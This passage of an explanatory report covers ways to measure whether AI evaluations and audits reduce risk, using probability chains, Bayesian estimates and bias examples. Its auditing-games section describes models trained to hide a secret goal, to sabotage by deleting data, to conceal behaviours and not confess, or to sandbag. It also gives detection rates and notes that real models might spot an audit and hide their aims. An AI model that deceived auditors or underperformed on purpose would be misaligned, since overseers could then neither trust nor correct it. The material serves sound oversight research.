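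Raising detection from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the overall chance from about 0.10 to 0.13, while doubling the rate at which developers act increases it to 0.20. Even perfect tests would raise it only to 0.14, because developers would still ignore most of the findings. But evaluators may have good reason to keep improving their tests, since they may know how to do that but not how to make developers act more often.

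Small errors in the starting probabilities also add up. If each of the four could be 0.1 too high or too low, the true result could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20. An evaluator that publishes a single figure for its effect on risk should also publish the range.

### Conditional probabilities

Each number after the first is a conditional probability, so it applies only to cases that got through the earlier steps. The 0.3 is the share of dangers that developers act on after tests have detected them and evaluators have reported them without distortion.

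A researcher can easily measure the wrong share by including many reports about minor flaws. Suppose she collects every evaluation report and finds that developers acted on 80 per cent. Using 0.8 in the calculation instead of 0.3 would raise the result from 0.10 to 0.27. But developers fix minor flaws because doing so takes little effort, so the figure is almost no evidence of how often they act on dangers that would delay a launch.

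Averages cause another problem when the same developers are good or bad at everything. Imagine that half of all dangerous models come from careful developers and half from careless ones:

| | Careful developers | Careless developers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Undistorted reporting | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Action | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Effective action | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
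| All four | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The average for each step is the same as before, but the overall chance is 0.18 instead of 0.10 because careful developers tend to succeed at all four steps together. The higher overall chance is not very reassuring, since evaluation does almost nothing to reduce the risk from careless developers' models.

There are good reasons to expect the links to be correlated like this. Bova and colleagues argued that competition can stop developers from building good tests or from acting on the results. A company in a close race might do neither. The correlation can also run the other way. A developer may test its most capable model very thoroughly but be least willing to delay it, because it would earn the most money.

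### What the product leaves out

The calculation assumes that a failure at any one step prevents all reduction in risk. In practice, a softened report may still persuade a developer to add a filter, and a later test may find a danger that an earlier one missed.

The calculation also attributes every success to the evaluator. If the developer's own staff would have found and dealt with 4 of the 10 dangers anyway, the evaluator's counterfactual effect is 6 in 100. The calculation omits indirect benefits for research, legislation and developers' caution.

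The omitted harms could be just as large. Tests in the starting case miss 30 of the 100 dangerous models. If the clean results lead developers to drop precautions that would have prevented accidents with 5 of those 30, the original gain of 10 falls to 5. Breaches during testing would reduce it further.

### Three responses out of four

The probability that developers act on a concerning result is the hardest number to estimate because so few cases are publicly known. If researchers found four such results and developers had acted on three, the estimate would be 75 per cent, but with only four cases it would be very uncertain.

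The researchers use Bayesian statistics to express the uncertainty. They start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate of action from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and update it with the four cases. With s actions in n cases, the updated mean is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so three actions in four cases give 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.95, so developers might act on fewer than a third of concerning results or on nearly all of them.

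With ten times as many cases and the same proportion, 30 in 40, the interval would narrow to about 0.60 to 0.86. Even if a developer acted on every concerning result, researchers starting from the same uniform prior would need to see 13 such results before they could be 95 per cent sure that it acts on more than four in five.

These figures are reliable only if the cases are independent and outsiders see a fair sample of them. Two decisions by the same chief executive a month apart are hardly independent. The sample is probably unfair, because a company has more reason to announce that it delayed a dangerous model than that it released one.

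An invented example shows how large the bias could be. Developers receive 100 concerning results and act on 30. The public learns of 24 of those 30, but of only 7 of the 70 that developers ignored. Outsiders who counted these 31 known cases would conclude that developers act on 77 per cent of concerning results, when the true rate is 30 per cent. Collecting more cases in the same way would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. Journalists and former employees may push the bias in the other direction, since they have more reason to reveal results that a company ignored.

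The best solution is to list the tests before anyone knows their results. If an evaluator publishes the date and subject of every test when it begins, outsiders can later ask what happened to each one, including those the developer never mentioned.

### Models with planted flaws

Auditing games test the detection link. One team trains a known flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it. Because the first team knows what the flaw is, it can measure how often the auditors are right.

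In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which it trained a model to have a goal and keep it secret, then challenged human research teams to discover the goal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains why such a game yields little data. Human auditors can't play again once they know the answer, their skill varies, and it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics.

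Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could play the same game many times from the same starting point. The agent chatted with the model, searched the model's training data and used interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions it found the hidden goal only 13 per cent of the time, partly because it stuck to its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar flaw.

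A January 2026 follow-up, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), came closer to a real pre-release test. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for a human auditor, who classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. Guessing at even odds for each model would produce that result once in 32 tries.

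The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent usually flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but those notes were lost among thousands of examples of other odd behaviour. The auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An audit can therefore fail because the auditor misinterprets the results, even when the test has detected the flaw. However, the saboteurs did not try to hide, so this game was much easier than catching a model that conceals its aims.

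In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used far more models. They trained 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They varied how they planted each behaviour and how they taught the model not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it could name ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right.

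The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second AI system write varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examine a model's inner workings helped with some models but did worse overall than the best methods that used only the model's output. This early result counts against the interpretability prediction in the table, although better tools could change it.

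The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. On models that had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confessing, most of the tool's advantage disappeared. So there is no single detection rate to put into the chain. An evaluator would have to specify the kind of flaw, and nobody knows which kind real training produces.

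An auditing game also needs sound models, because an auditor who flags every model will never miss a flawed one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave testers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. The testers missed one of the two and wrongly flagged all three sound models, so they classified only one of the five correctly. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues said their sample was too small to estimate detection rates.

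False alarms can also weaken the action link. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 7 of them along with 30 of the 90 safe ones. Only 7 of its 37 alarms, or 19 per cent, are correct. A chief executive who learns this will probably ignore more alarms, so a more sensitive test could lead to less action.

Redwood Research pointed out that it is unclear how well results from these games apply to real models. Researchers choose the planted flaws, and a real flaw might be one nobody has imagined. Real models may also detect an audit and hide their aims. A game allows a clean comparison of models with and without the planted flaw, but only for that flaw.

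### Two audits of the same model

Duplicate audits test detection on real models. If two evaluators examine the same model independently, the overlap between their findings shows roughly how much each missed.

Suppose the first evaluator finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The first has found 6 of the second's 10, or 60 per cent. If its 12 flaws are also 60 per cent of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together the evaluators have found 16, so about 4 remain. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

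The method assumes that the evaluators miss flaws for unrelated reasons. If there are 10 more flaws that neither evaluator's methods could find, the real total is 30 and the first evaluator's detection rate is 40 per cent.

Researchers can test the reporting link with pairs of audits in which the developer pays one auditor and an independent fund pays the other. If the developer's auditor is milder in 15 of 20 pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a result at least this favourable to the developer only about 2 per cent of the time.

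Honest auditors may also disagree. TechNet, a group of technology executives, complained that Illinois would require "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor expected both small specialist firms and large accounting firms to do the work. If the developer hires an accounting firm and the fund hires specialists, their reports could differ because of the auditors' expertise rather than who paid them. To separate the two, researchers would need to match the auditors by expertise or swap who pays whom.

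Duplicate audits also can't show what the developer would have done without an audit, and the developer may treat both auditors better if it knows somebody will compare them.

Brundage and colleagues wanted companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. They also proposed an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. Such a body could order a second audit even if the developer had not volunteered for one.

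### Assigning auditors at random

Assigning auditors at random tests whether letting companies choose their own distorts the reports. This worked in Gujarat partly because there were so many factories. With six AI developers, a lottery might assign auditors to three and let the other three choose their own. There are 20 ways to divide six companies into two such groups. Even the clearest result, in which all three assigned auditors wrote harsher reports than all three chosen ones, would occur by chance one time in 20 if choosing the auditor had no effect.

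Researchers could instead randomise smaller pieces of work. If each developer has ten separate questions for auditors every year, a lottery could assign the auditor for half of them, which gives 60 comparisons a year instead of six. The comparisons wouldn't be fully independent, because the same staff answer many of the questions, and a strict auditor on one question may make them more cautious on the others. Illinois lets developers choose their auditors, so the developers would have to agree to the lottery.

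An evaluator could test whether its reports lead to repairs by randomly delaying some reports of minor flaws. If it finds 40 low-risk bugs, it could report a random 20 immediately and the rest 30 days later. If the developer has fixed 16 of the reported bugs and 6 of the unreported ones before the second report, the first report caused about 10 extra repairs. A developer that fixes bugs quickly may still refuse to delay a launch, so this test doesn't measure the evaluator's whole effect. Leaving some dangerous models unevaluated would measure that most clearly, but it would be reckless.

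### Tracing a decision and registering it beforehand

Process tracing tests the action link by using dated internal records to reconstruct how somebody made a decision. Researchers list the decision's possible causes and look for evidence that would be surprising if one of them were the real cause.

In the invented case, the chief executive postponed the launch by a month after receiving the evaluator's report. If the release calendar shows that he had already moved the date because of a computer shortage, the report didn't cause the delay, though it may have led to the filter. If he had approved the original date that morning and, after reading the report, wrote that the company couldn't launch with 7 successes in 20, the report very probably caused the delay. Similar records could show whether METR's November findings hastened Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold.

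Under the Illinois law, developers must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Levi and colleagues. Researchers would also need emails, minutes and draft plans, which developers may withhold as confidential or legally privileged. People who expect outsiders to read their records may write them to look responsible. Even with complete records, researchers can't observe what a company would have decided without the report, and the company may have had several good reasons to wait.

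Under registration, the developer gives an outsider two plans before a test starts. One sets out what the developer will do if there is no test, such as releasing the model on 1 March without a new filter. The other sets out its response to each possible score. If the model then succeeds in 7 of 20 attempts and the developer waits for a filter, researchers can compare that decision with its plans.

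An if-then commitment lacks the first plan, so it can't show whether the company would have built the filter anyway. Registration has weaknesses too. The company might register a reckless plan to make its later caution look impressive, or promise a response so mild that it is certain to follow through. Writing the plans down may also make its managers more likely to act, in which case the results wouldn't apply to companies that don't register.

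Drills could test whether a warning reaches anyone with authority. With the board's approval, an outsider could enter a fictitious but worrying result in the company's reporting system, record who sees it, and end the drill before anyone changes a product. Such a drill would have been useful at OpenAI, where the leaders who handled an outage in early July 2026 didn't know about the agents' message board. A drill can't show whether leaders would accept a costly delay, because it ends before they have to delay anything.

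### Comparing states and countries

In principle, researchers could test whether laws make developers accept audits and act on them by comparing companies in Illinois with companies elsewhere. They would first have to classify the laws correctly. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York required a single independent audit when a company first qualified. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California law.

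The bigger difficulty is that almost every major developer falls under the same laws. Mondaq points out that the American state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based. Researchers therefore have no similar group of companies outside the laws to use as a comparison. Developers also usually train one model for many markets, so a safeguard added because of a European evaluation may protect Americans too. Researchers would then see no difference between Europe and the United States, even though the European rule had worked in both.

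Comparing companies before and after a law takes effect avoids some of these problems, but companies don't wait for that date to change. According to Mondaq, OpenAI released a governance framework aligned with the California, New York and Illinois laws on the day the Illinois House passed its bill. A comparison that used January 2028 as the starting date would treat the framework as unrelated to the Illinois law.

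New companies may provide a better comparison. If a developer's revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2029, its first compulsory audit will come in 2030, two years after those of the existing large developers. Researchers could study how its testing and release decisions change while the others' legal duties stay the same. But a company that has just grown that large will also have new investors, more staff and more capable models, any of which could change how it treats a bad test result.
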